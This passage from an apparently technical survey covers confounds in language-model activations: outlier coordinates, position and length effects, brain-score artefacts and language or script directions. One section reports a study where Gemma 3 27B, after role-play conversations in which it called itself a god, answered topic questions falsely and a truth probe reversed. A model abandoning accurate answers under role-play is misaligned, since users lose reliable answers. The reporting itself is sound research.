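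Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, split the residual stream into two channels, one meant to stay free of such outliers. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, the first-token outlier still formed in that channel. This result is compatible with Sun and colleagues' explanation, because Vemula's design is a variation on the pre-norm transformer.

Another explanation for massive activations involves training, which adjusts a model's weights using gradients, measures of how the model's error would change if each number changed slightly. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that when many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients all pass back through it and add up. The rescaling step divides these gradients by the size of the activation, so a very large activation keeps them small. When the researchers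 weakened the gradients in another way, the massive activations shrank but the sinks remained, as McClendon and colleagues report.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) offers further support, since a gate on attention in Pythia-410M reduced both the gradients and the massive activations. But the gate also reduced attention to the first token, so the result fits Sun and colleagues' account equally well.

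The gradient account explains why a large activation might be useful but not what stops it from growing. McClendon and colleagues attribute the limit to weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. In their small models, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. Consistent with this pattern, the largest activation in Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model was 3,818 with weight decay and 12,275 without it.

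McClendon and colleagues also found that chance determines which coordinates become massive. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed had no top-three coordinates in common. A list of outlier coordinates from one model is therefore no use for another, even one with the same design. In one run, the top three coordinates' share of the token's squared norm grew from 55% early in training to 99% at the end.

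It is also unclear why the middle layers don't cancel the massive values, which they could easily do. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, found that these layers hardly read the affected coordinates, although they keep adding to them. This "read-blindness" appeared earlier in training than the feed-forward amplifier, which they present as evidence that the amplifier is not the main cause. Their account only partly conflicts with that of Sun and colleagues, who also found that massive activations formed without the usual feed-forward design, though at about a sixth of the size.

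### Cosine similarity and rogue dimensions

The effect of extreme coordinates on similarity measures was a puzzle before researchers had traced their origin. In later layers of transformers, the activations of two random words often have a high cosine similarity, as though all activations lay in a narrow cone. The usual name for this is anisotropy, and its usual measure is the average cosine similarity of random pairs. (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the word for the share of the leading direction instead.)

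Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that one to five coordinates were responsible. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they calculated each coordinate's contribution for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four older models with 768 coordinates each. They then removed the coordinate that contributed most, recomputed the similarities, and calculated how much of the variance in the original similarities the new ones explained.

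| Model and layer | Average similarity | Contribution of largest coordinate | Variance explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% |

In BERT and XLNet, removing one of the 768 coordinates almost completely changed which pairs of representations counted as similar. In GPT-2, removing one coordinate had little effect, but removing three reduced agreement with the original similarities to 23%. Timkey and van Schijndel called these coordinates rogue dimensions.

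Outlier coordinates are closely related to massive activations. In all four models, they responded strongly to the first position, to full stops, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between two first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 between tokens at other positions.

A coordinate can distort similarity through its mean or its variance. If it is large but constant, it raises all similarities, and subtracting the mean fixes this. Such a coordinate does not affect PCA, because a constant has no variance. If a coordinate varies widely, it still dominates after the mean is subtracted, which is why subtracting the mean helped little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Subtracting the mean and then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation worked best overall. Similarities in late layers then matched human ratings of word similarity about as well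 as those in middle layers, so the late layers already contained the information about meaning.

Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual coordinates to zero and measured how the models' predictions changed. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated similarity had almost no effect, which is another case of large variance without matching importance. But they tested only the last four layers, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' intervention shows that massive activations can strongly affect attention in earlier layers.

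### Word frequency

The word vectors that preceded transformers also had dominant directions. Systems such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word one fixed vector, whatever its context. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that these vectors share a large common component, with a norm between a sixth and a half of the average word vector's. After they subtracted it, about 10 of 300 directions still held much of the variance. A word's position along the top two depended strongly on how often the word occurs.

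Their remedy, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean, runs PCA, and removes each vector's components along the first few directions, roughly one per hundred coordinates. This reverses the usual practice of keeping the largest components and discarding the smallest. For GloVe, removing two directions raised the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.46 to 0.52 on a set of rare words, but on one small, older set the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.74. Timkey and van Schijndel found the method generally effective for transformers too, except in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. A later section compares it with whitening and other removal methods.

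Frequency might also shape the dominant directions in transformers. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that the vectors of frequent tokens settle early in training. They measured how far each token's starting vector moved around its average position across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the correlation between this distance and the logarithm of token frequency was about −0.5. In EuroBERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words on data that give several languages similar weight, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and +0.1 for the larger.

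The rest of the argument assumes that the vectors lie near a curved surface. Close to any point, the surface is almost flat, and its deviation from flatness grows only with the square of the distance from that point. If frequent tokens stay close to their centres, most of the variation during training is along the few flat directions, so training updates the weights most along these directions. Later activations then vary even more along them, which strengthens the next updates. Bernas and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that sentence structure occupies prominent directions, and suggest that the leading directions may reflect syntax and frequency more than meaning.

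To test this, they took the main directions of activations early in training and compared the size of weight updates along them with the size of updates along an equal number of other directions. The updates were often more than ten times as large along the main directions, especially early on. But a weight's gradient is the product of the activation and a signal from later layers, so directions with large activations tend to receive large updates whatever they represent. The experiment supports the idea that training reinforces dominant directions, but it doesn't test whether those directions encode syntax or frequency. The most direct evidence for frequency is still the pattern Mu and Viswanath found in static word vectors.

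## Position in the text and text length

Leaving out the first token removes the largest effect of position on activations, but smaller ones remain. In GPT-2, the direction of largest variance among the other tokens still corresponds to position. Activations also drift slowly through a text, and when an analyst reduces a text to a single vector, the text's length affects that vector.

### Separating position from text

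Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation into four parts. They took many texts of equal length and wrote the activation at position t of text c as

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

Here μ is the mean of all activations. The position part, pos(t), is the mean activation at position t over all texts, minus μ. The text part, ctx(c), is the mean activation over all positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is whatever remains, including most of the information about individual words.

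An invented example with one coordinate, two texts and two positions shows the calculation.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Text mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Text B | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| Position mean | 7 | 11 | 9 |

The overall mean is 9, so the position parts are −2 and +2, and the text parts are −3 and +3. Adding these to 9 gives 4 and 8 for text A and 10 and 14 for text B. Each actual value differs from the corresponding sum by 1, and these differences are the residuals. The total variance is 14, of which position contributes 4, text 9 and the residual 1. These contributions add up exactly to the total variance whenever all texts have the same length.

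Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to four models, using about 6,400 texts of 512 tokens and leaving out the first token. They estimated the rank of the position part, the number of its directions that stand out from noise. They also calculated the position part's relative norm, which is the largest singular value of the position parts divided by that of the activations after subtracting μ.

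| Model | How the model encodes position | Rank of position part | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Adds a vector for each position at the start | 11.4–11.7 | 0.76–0.84 |
| BERT | Adds a vector for each position at the start | 12.5–12.6 | 0.76–0.78 |
| BLOOM | Penalises distant tokens in attention | 10.0–10.2 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotates vectors inside attention | 8.7–9.4 | 0.07–0.21 |

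The figures are averages over layers, and the ranges cover different collections of text. Position occupies about ten of the 768 to 4,096 available directions, but the size of its contribution varies greatly between models.

The square of the relative norm compares the largest variance that position produces along any one direction with the largest variance of the activations along any one direction, so it is not position's share of the total variance. In GPT-2 on web text, the relative norm is at least 0.97 up to the eighth of 12 layers. Position therefore accounts for at least 94% of the variance along some direction, and no other direction varies much more than that one. If PCA is run on these layers, the first component will probably represent position, even if the first token is excluded. In the last layer, the relative norm drops to 0.08. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer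 needs position there because the next step is the prediction itself.

They also found that the position and text parts are almost at right angles in GPT-2 and BERT, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05. Removing the position directions from these models would therefore remove little of what distinguishes texts from each other. In BLOOM and Llama 2 the similarity is 0.15–0.32, so the two parts are harder to separate.

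### Why the size of the position part varies

The way a model encodes position probably explains much of the difference. GPT-2 and BERT learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's starting vector, so position is in the residual stream before the first layer. BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vector to the residual stream. BLOOM lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance. Llama 2 rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with position, so the attention score depends on the distance between the tokens.

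Song and Zhong's figures fit this explanation. Before the first layer, the relative norm is 1.00 in GPT-2 on web text but 0.01 in BLOOM and 0.04 in Llama 2. In BLOOM it rises to about 0.3 by the middle layers, so the layers must write position into the residual stream.

In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) trained versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, that differed in how they encoded position. In the version with no position encoding, only about the first four tokens had distinct position parts after the first layer, and all later positions looked alike. By the seventh layer, every position had a distinct part.

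A model can infer position without positional encodings because tokens later in the text have more tokens to attend to. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token receives a share of 1/t at position t, so the amount of first-token information in an activation indicates the token's position.

To test whether the position part of later activations comes from the first few tokens, Dong and colleagues removed that part from what attention read at certain tokens. They then compared the position parts that formed after token 256 with the originals. Removing the position part at the first four tokens lowered the cosine similarity to −0.18 in the model without position encoding and to 0.17 in the model with Llama's rotations. Perplexity rose from below 8 to above 1,000 in both. Removing it at tokens 4 to 256 left similarities of 0.90 and 0.99. The models therefore build their representation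 of later positions from the first few tokens, and they predict text poorly without it.

In a version where each token could attend only to the previous 512, the number of distinct position parts grew by about 512 with each layer, as position information travelled one window further. Dong and colleagues also ran the models on texts of 8,192 tokens, four times the length used in training. In most versions, the position parts changed rapidly beyond the training length and no longer resembled those within it. Including texts of that length in an analysis adds a kind of variation that shorter texts don't have.

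Position encoding may not explain the whole difference between the four models, which also differ in size and training data. The relative norm for Llama 2, though already low at 0.07–0.21, may also overstate the smooth effect of position. On web text, a single direction holds at least 95% of the squared length of the model's position part in nearly every layer for which Song and Zhong report results. We would expect this if massive activations remained at other tokens, such as the first full stop, which tends to come early in a text. The relative norm would then partly measure where those tokens fall.

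### Why position looks like a spiral

Song and Zhong plotted the position parts with PCA and found smooth curves, often spirals, in all four models. Such curves arise whenever neighbouring positions have similar activations and the similarity changes gradually with distance.

Under these conditions, each coordinate of pos(t) is a smooth function of t, and a few slow waves can approximate it well. In a text of T tokens, the slowest wave is cos(πt/T), which falls once from 1 to −1. The next two are cos(2πt/T), which falls and then rises, and cos(3πt/T). If the similarity of two positions depends only on the distance between them, the principal components are approximately these waves, slowest first. Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, because cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1. The third component twists the curve out of the plane.

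Song and Zhong proved a bound on how well slow waves describe the position parts. Take the table of cosine similarities between all pairs of positions. For any number of waves k and any order m, some combination of the k slowest waves reproduces the table with an error of at most

6 / (8k)^m × D(m)

The error is the largest singular value of the difference between the two tables, divided by T. D(m) uses differences of order m to measure how abruptly the similarities change from one position to the next. With ten waves and m = 2, the first factor is 6/6,400, less than a thousandth. If the similarities change smoothly, D(m) stays moderate and ten waves are enough. In GPT-2, the ten slowest waves account for more than 99% of the pattern of similarities.

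A spiral in a PCA plot is evidence that something changes gradually along the text, but not that the model computes with a spiral. Even when Song and Zhong gave BLOOM sequences of random tokens, slow waves accounted for 96% of the pattern, so the shape doesn't require meaningful text. But in a small transformer that they trained to add numbers, the similarities jumped abruptly from one position to the next, and the ten slowest waves accounted for only about half of the pattern.

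### A position that the model counts

In some cases researchers have shown that a model does compute with such a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, decides where to break lines. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, work out how many remain, and judge whether the next word fits. Its input is tokens, which vary in length, so it cannot get the character count directly from a token's position.

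Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. After the second layer, they averaged the activations for each number of characters since the last line break, which gave 150 mean vectors. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these means, and in those six dimensions the means formed a twisting curve. (The 95% refers only to the variance among the means, not to the variance of all activations.)

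A curved line allows a linear function to respond most strongly to counts near 40, whereas on a straight line, which would be simpler, the function can only rise or fall from one end to the other. The researchers found ten latents, in a dictionary similar to that of an SAE, that each respond to a limited range of counts, with wider ranges at higher counts. Giving every count its own direction would allow the same selectivity but would use 150 dimensions.

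They tested in two ways whether the model uses the curve. First, they removed the directions that contain it, which greatly worsened predictions where the next token was a line break but had little effect elsewhere. Then they took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the mean activation for that count and added the mean for another. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, and editing only the six dimensions was enough to do this.

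Removing the character count from the model's activations would impair its handling of text with fixed line widths, even though the count is a nuisance factor in studies of topic or tone and hardly matters in other prose. Few other position effects have been tested this way, so it is unclear how much of the position-related variation in other models' activations serves a similar purpose.

### Slow changes along a text

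Within a text, the topic shifts, events follow one another and speakers take turns, so the activations of nearby tokens have more in common than those of distant ones. The decomposition above doesn't capture this, because it treats whatever a text's activations have in common as constant throughout.

*Priors in Time* measured how much an activation has in common with those before it in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers projected each activation onto the span of the preceding tokens' activations, finding the linear combination closest to it. They then divided the variance of the projections by the variance of the activations. With the previous 500 tokens, this ratio reached 80%.

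The projection uses the current activation to choose up to 500 weights, so the 80% doesn't measure how predictable an activation is. The projection would fit fairly well even if the earlier tokens were irrelevant. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 coordinates, so 500 random directions would capture 22% of a random vector. Activations from an unrelated text would capture more than 22% of an activation, because different texts share a few directions of large variance.

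The researchers also found that activations become more varied as a text goes on. At each position, they took activations from many texts, scaled them to unit length and averaged the squared cosine similarity of all pairs. The inverse of this average is an effective number of dimensions, which equals k if the activations spread evenly over k orthogonal directions. This number rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

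Position therefore affects the spread of activations as well as their mean. Subtracting pos(t) corrects the mean but leaves late tokens more varied than early ones. This extra variation is also a problem for SAEs that use a fixed number of latents for every token, since later activations may need more latents.

Slow change also means that the tokens of one text are not independent observations. Suppose that some coordinate has the same correlation r between any two tokens of a text. For estimating its mean, n tokens are then worth only

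n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 500 tokens and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to about 5. A dataset of a million tokens from 2,000 texts may look enormous, but for properties of whole texts, such as the task or topic, it is closer to a sample of 2,000.

### Predictable and novel parts

*Priors in Time* proposes Temporal Feature Analysis, a method that separates slow changes from fast ones. It writes each activation as the sum of a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer computes the predictable part by converting the current and earlier activations into latents, comparing the current one with the earlier ones, and taking a weighted average of the earlier ones. An SAE with few active latents then reconstructs the remainder, which is the novel part. Training adjusts the attention layer and the SAE together to reduce the total reconstruction error.

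In Gemma-2-2B, the full method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs, explaining 73–79% of the variance. Its two parts contributed very differently.

| Part | Share of the reconstruction's norm | Variance explained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 74–80% | 11–17% |
| Novel | 20–26% | 64–66% |

The predictable part is large but changes slowly, while the novel part is small but different at every token, so the predictable part's share of the norm can exceed its share of the variance. *Priors in Time* presents the 80% share of the norm as in line with the 80% from the projection, but the first is a share of length and the second a share of variance. A version of the method that had only the predictable part gives a better indication of how predictable the variance is. It explained 29–40% of the variance.

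The predictable part mostly contains information about context. In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, its latents were much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. The latents of ordinary SAEs mainly grouped tokens by word, so "and" had similar latents in different events. In conversations, the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and changed smoothly from early to late tokens.

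The task in a prompt usually stays the same throughout, so it should belong to the slow part. Isolating the slow part removes much of the variation between individual words and could make human task categories easier to find. But topic, speaker and position also change slowly, and this method does not separate the task from them.

The split also depends on the layer. The main results come from halfway through the models, but at about 80% of the depth of Llama-3.1-8B, the predictable part no longer dominated the norm. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context that the next prediction doesn't need.

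### Directions that reverse during a conversation

In the cases so far, a direction keeps its meaning while activations move along it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a direction's meaning can also change.

They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B on yes/no questions, balanced so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". For each question, they recorded the activation at the answer token, once with "yes" and once with "no", and trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. They then inserted a conversation before the question and compared the probe's scores for the true and false answers. A positive difference, or margin, means the probe still scores the true answer higher.

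In a first version of the probe, the margin became negative after only a short exchange in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the assistant gave wrong answers. The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe's direction had to work in both situations.

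Even this direction reversed in longer conversations. In one, the assistant discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum.

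The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95% in both conversations. It fell from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness, and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras.

The length of the conversation can't explain this, since the general questions came after the same text. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin also swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories, which the user had requested, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the change to the role the model is playing. Conversations written by another model had the same effect as the model's own. The change was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter version.

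The study covers only a few conversations, several of them deliberately extreme, and it doesn't show that the model uses this direction to choose its answers. The direction may also have always represented something like agreement with the current role rather than truth, since the two match in an ordinary short prompt. In either case, an analyst can't assume that a direction found in short prompts has the same meaning late in a conversation. Subtracting the mean for each position would not help, because the direction reversed for some questions and not for others at the same position.

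### How length enters the pooled vector

Once an analyst pools a text's activations into one vector, position becomes length. Song and Zhong's decomposition makes it possible to see how. For a text c with n tokens, the common pooling methods give

last token = μ + pos(n) + ctx(c) + resid(c,n)

mean = μ + average of pos(1) … pos(n) + ctx(c) + average residual

sum = n × mean

The parts here come from a collection of longer texts. In models whose attention only looks backwards, later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the position parts also apply to shorter texts of the same kind. But in a short text, the average residual is no longer exactly zero.

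With last-token pooling, a text's length affects its vector through pos(n), the position part of the final token's activation. In a model like GPT-2, where position dominates most layers, last-token vectors from texts of different lengths should vary mainly with length.

Taking the mean removes position completely if all texts have the maximum length T, because the position parts then add up to zero, but not if texts are shorter. Suppose the position part follows the slowest wave, a·cos(πt/T). Its average is 0.64a over a text half the maximum length and 0.98a over a text a tenth of the maximum length. The mean vectors of short texts therefore keep almost all of the position part of early tokens.

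Length also affects how much mean vectors vary. If the residuals of different tokens were independent, the variance of their mean over n tokens would be proportional to 1/n, so it would be ten times as large for texts of 10 tokens as for texts of 100. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring tokens are correlated. Short texts still tend to lie further from the centre, and a clustering method may group them separately or treat them as outliers for that reason alone.

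Sum pooling depends most strongly on length, because it multiplies everything by n, including the overall mean μ. Suppose that half the texts have 20 tokens and half have 40, that μ has a norm of 10, and that two equally common tasks shift every token by 1 unit in opposite directions at right angles to μ. Ignoring position effects, the sums for short and long texts are centred 200 units apart, contributing a variance of 0.25 × 200² = 10,000. The task shifts the sums by 20 units in short texts and 40 in long ones, for an average variance of 1,000. Length therefore produces ten times as much variance as the task. With mean pooling, the task would contribute a variance of 1 and length would contribute none.

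Cosine similarity hides this difference, because a text's sum and mean point in the same direction. But the two methods give different results if the analyst first subtracts the average over all texts, as PCA does.

Maximum pooling also depends on text length, because a longer text has more chances to produce an extreme value. On average, the largest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 is 2.5 standard deviations above.

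Length is also likely to correlate with the label. Requests for a summary usually include the text to be summarised, while arithmetic problems tend to be short, so a probe trained to identify the task could succeed by measuring length. The simplest protection is to compare texts of equal length. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, generated sentences of exactly 17 words for their main experiments and cut samples of natural text to the same length. They also built four similar grammars with shorter sentences to study the effect of length separately. Texts with the same number of words can still differ in their number of tokens, because some words consist of several tokens. Using a short fixed length also excludes the long prompts that people often send to models.

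### Brain scores from an untrained model

Some neuroscientists have mistaken the effects of text length and position for a resemblance between language models and the brain. To compare the two, researchers record people's brain activity while they read, then try to predict the recordings from a model's activations for the same text. The accuracy of the prediction is the model's brain score. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues found that even untrained models, whose weights are random, had brain scores well above chance. Some researchers took this as a sign that the transformer design itself processes language much as the brain does.

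Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the data, focusing on brain scans of people reading short passages. The scans came from two experiments, one with 384 sentences and the other with 243, and were taken once after each sentence. The researchers summed the activations of GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, over the tokens of each sentence. They then tested how much of the brain score two simple properties could explain: the number of words in the sentence and its position in the passage.

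For the untrained model, these two properties accounted for 98.4% of the score in the first experiment and 100% in the second. Adding the model's activations to them did not significantly improve the prediction at any location in the brain.

Both properties affect the activations even in an untrained model. The feed-forward part contains a function that reduces negative inputs to almost nothing and passes positive ones through. Its outputs therefore have a positive average even when the weights are random, and each token adds this average to the sum, which produces the nμ term in the formula for sum pooling. Sentence position enters through the vectors that GPT-2 adds for each position. Before training these vectors are random, but they are the same for every text, so sentences at the same place in different passages receive similar sums.

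Length and position accounted for 39% of the trained model's score in the first experiment and 61% in the second. Adding word vectors that ignore context raised these figures to 81% and 90%. The scores were low, with the trained model predicting only 3–4% of the variance in the recordings. In another dataset, recorded with electrodes on the surface of the brain, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of the trained model's score.

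Feghhi and colleagues found a second problem. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. Brain activity changes slowly, much as activations do, so a scan resembles others from the same passage whatever the sentences mean. The researchers built a predictor that used no language, only which passage a scan came from and how close in time it was to other scans. When the data were split at random, this predictor beat GPT2-XL in both experiments.

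Keeping each passage entirely in the training set or the test set, instead of splitting it between them, almost reversed the ranking of the model's layers. The early and late layers had predicted best before, and now the middle ones did. The same problem can affect a probe on activations if tokens from one text appear in both its training and test data. Assigning each text entirely to one set prevents this.

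## Language and script

A text usually stays in one language, and activations from texts in several languages often form one cluster per language. Part of the difference between the clusters is a constant shift, which an analyst can subtract. The rest is harder to remove, and the model needs some of the language information to reply in the right language.

### One mean per language

The idea of a constant shift comes from early research on multilingual BERT, a model that Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. In 2019, Pires and colleagues noticed that subtracting the average difference between two languages made it easier to match sentences with their translations. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, built on this observation. They proposed that an activation consists of a part that identifies the language and a part that holds the meaning:

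h ≈ m(g) + s

Here m(g) is the mean activation of texts in language g, and s is the remainder, which should be the same for a sentence and its translation. Estimating m(g) requires only a sample of texts in that language, with no translations. Centring by language means subtracting m(g) from the activation of every text in language g. A follow-up paper, *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020), explains why m(g) should contain little information about what the texts say. Function words such as "the" and "of" occur in most sentences of a language, so their effects remain in the average, while the content varies and mostly cancels out.

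Centring works perfectly in the two-axis example from the first section. It moves the mean of each language to zero on axis 1, leaving only noise with a variance of 1. Axis 2, which encodes the task and has a variance of 2, then becomes the first principal component.

This depends on both tasks being equally common in each language. If 90% of the English prompts asked for arithmetic and 90% of the French prompts asked for a summary, the language means would also differ on axis 2, at +0.8 and −0.8. Subtracting them would shrink the distance between the average arithmetic prompt and the average summary prompt from 2 to 0.72. Centring by language therefore removes part of any property that correlates with language in the data.

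Libovický and colleagues tested centring on real activations by taking 3,000 sentences in six languages and searching for each sentence's translation by cosine similarity. With mean pooling, centring raised the success rate from 78% to 84% in multilingual BERT and from 88% to 92% in XLM-R, a later model from Meta. When they instead mapped each language linearly onto English, fitting each map on at most 3,000 translated sentences, the success rate reached 98% in multilingual BERT and nearly 100% in XLM-R, so languages differ by more than a constant shift.

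The evidence is less clear on how much information centring removes about the language. In the 2019 paper, centring reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the language from 92% to 29%. In the 2020 paper, accuracy fell only from 96% to 85%. If all languages have exactly the same mean, a linear classifier trained in the usual way should do no better than chance, as a later section explains. The 85% accuracy therefore suggests that the means the researchers subtracted didn't quite match those of the vectors they classified.

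Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed in *It's not Greek to mBERT* how strongly language can dominate clustering. They used k-means to group the last-layer activations of random words in 15 languages into 15 clusters. The V-measure, which rates how well the clusters match the languages from 0 to 100%, was 80.5%. It fell to 11.4% after they removed the directions that linear classifiers used to identify the language.

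They also used language means to translate single words. They took the vector the model uses to score an English word as a possible output, subtracted the English mean and added the mean of another language. The correct translation was then among the ten closest words in 46% of cases, compared with 24% without the shift.

### Eighty-eight languages in XLM-R

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) examined how activations still differ between languages once their means coincide. They used the 270-million-parameter version of XLM-R, which, like BERT, was trained to fill in hidden words. For each of 88 languages, they computed the mean activation of about 262,000 tokens of web text and the directions of largest variance around it. The mean and these directions define the language's subspace. Across languages, the median subspace had 335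 dimensions out of 768.

Projecting an activation h onto the subspace of language B gives

μ(B) + V(B) V(B)ᵀ (h − μ(B))

where μ(B) is the mean of language B and the columns of V(B) are its directions. The projection keeps whatever varies along B's directions and replaces everything else with B's mean.

When Chang and colleagues projected activations onto the subspace for the text's own language, the model predicted the text almost as well as before. Projecting onto another language's subspace made predictions much worse, but in the middle layers most of this loss disappeared if they first shifted that subspace to pass through the mean activation for the text's own language. The directions of variation are therefore similar across languages, and the subspaces differ mainly in position. In layers 6 to 11, two centred subspaces differed on average by the equivalent of a rotation of less than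 five degrees.

The researchers used linear discriminant analysis to find the directions that separate languages best. Unlike PCA, this method uses labels to find directions along which groups lie far apart relative to the spread within them. Along the first two directions, languages grouped loosely by family in the middle layers. They grouped more by script in the early layers and the last one, which are closer to the input and output tokens. The directions barely changed between layers 5 and 9.

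All languages shared directions for other properties, including position in the text and the distinction between nouns, verbs and adjectives. Even when the data included all languages, position formed spirals along the directions of largest variance, so language does not necessarily dominate the leading components.

Chang and colleagues then edited activations while the model was filling in words. They shifted activations in language A by μ(B) − μ(A), projected them onto B's subspace, and counted how many predicted tokens belonged to each language's vocabulary.

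| | Tokens from original language | Tokens from target language |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75% | 10% |
| Shifted and projected | 21% | 47% |

The figures are averaged over language pairs and edited layers. The 10% in the first row reflects words that both vocabularies contain. Moving the mean changes the language of the output, so the language component affects which words the model produces.

The web texts were not translations of each other, so the language means may also reflect differences in typical topics between, say, Finnish and Thai websites. More than half of the languages were Indo-European, which may make the subspaces look more alike than they would in a more varied sample.

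### Whether languages mix in the middle layers

Many researchers describe the middle layers of multilingual models as largely independent of language. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) supports this view with plots of activations for the same maths problems in several languages, including t-SNE plots for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The languages form separate clusters near the input and output but mix in the middle layers.

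Martins and Dunn (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, finding that these features are represented "everywhere". They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament through Llama 3.2 1B in Spanish, Portuguese and French, averaged the activations across each sentence's tokens, and compared the result with the mean for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of sentences were closest to the mean of their own language. A linear classifier for 200 languages also did about equally well at every layer, with an average F1 score (which combines missed and false identifications) of 0.88–0.91.

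These results are compatible, because even a small shift can identify a language if it is consistent. Suppose the mean activations of two languages are 5 units apart in a space of 2,048 coordinates, the size of Llama 3.2 1B's activations, and each coordinate varies independently with a variance of 1. Assigning each text to the language with the nearer mean is then correct for 99.4% of texts. Yet language contributes only 6.25 to a total variance of about 2,054, or 0.3%. The average squared distance between two texts is 4,096 if they share a language and 4,121 if they don't, so a text's closest neighbours would come from both languages and a t-SNE plot would show the languages mixed.

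Martins and Dunn's figures therefore show that language remains detectable at every layer, but they do not establish the paper's conclusion that it remains "the major factor organizing the embedding space". The paper also tests only one small model.

Researchers don't yet know why some models separate languages more than others. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) proposes that language takes up more of the activation when it is easy to recognise and useful for predicting the output. This extends Lampinen and colleagues' finding that easily learned features take up more variance.

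Language can affect even an analysis that uses only summary statistics of activations. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) used text in 15 African languages to look for activation statistics that predict how difficult an example is. The angular spread of an example's activations depended strongly on its language. If a model performs worse in some languages than in others, such a statistic will seem to measure difficulty when it mostly identifies the language.

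### Writing systems

Some variation in activations that seems to come from language is actually due to script. Hindi, for example, is written in both Devanagari and Latin letters, so researchers can change the script without changing the language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this for many languages in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They looked for neurons and SAE latents in Llama and Gemma models that were active mainly for one language.

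Verma and colleagues found that the units for a language in its own script hardly overlapped with the units for the same language in Latin letters. The shared units usually made up less than 30% of either set. The units for romanised text also had almost no overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words of each sentence made much less difference, and for languages with distinctive scripts the overlap with the original units often exceeded 70%. These units therefore respond mostly to written form and hardly at all to grammar. But the researchers selected the units most specific to one kind of text, so other parts of the activation may still be common to both scripts.

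Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, found evidence of such common parts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they computed the difference between the mean activations for Hindi or Arabic sentences in their own script and in Latin letters. Adding this difference at every layer switched the script of the model's answers and largely preserved their meaning. For example, when asked in Devanagari how to manage time better, the model answered in Hindi written in Latin letters.

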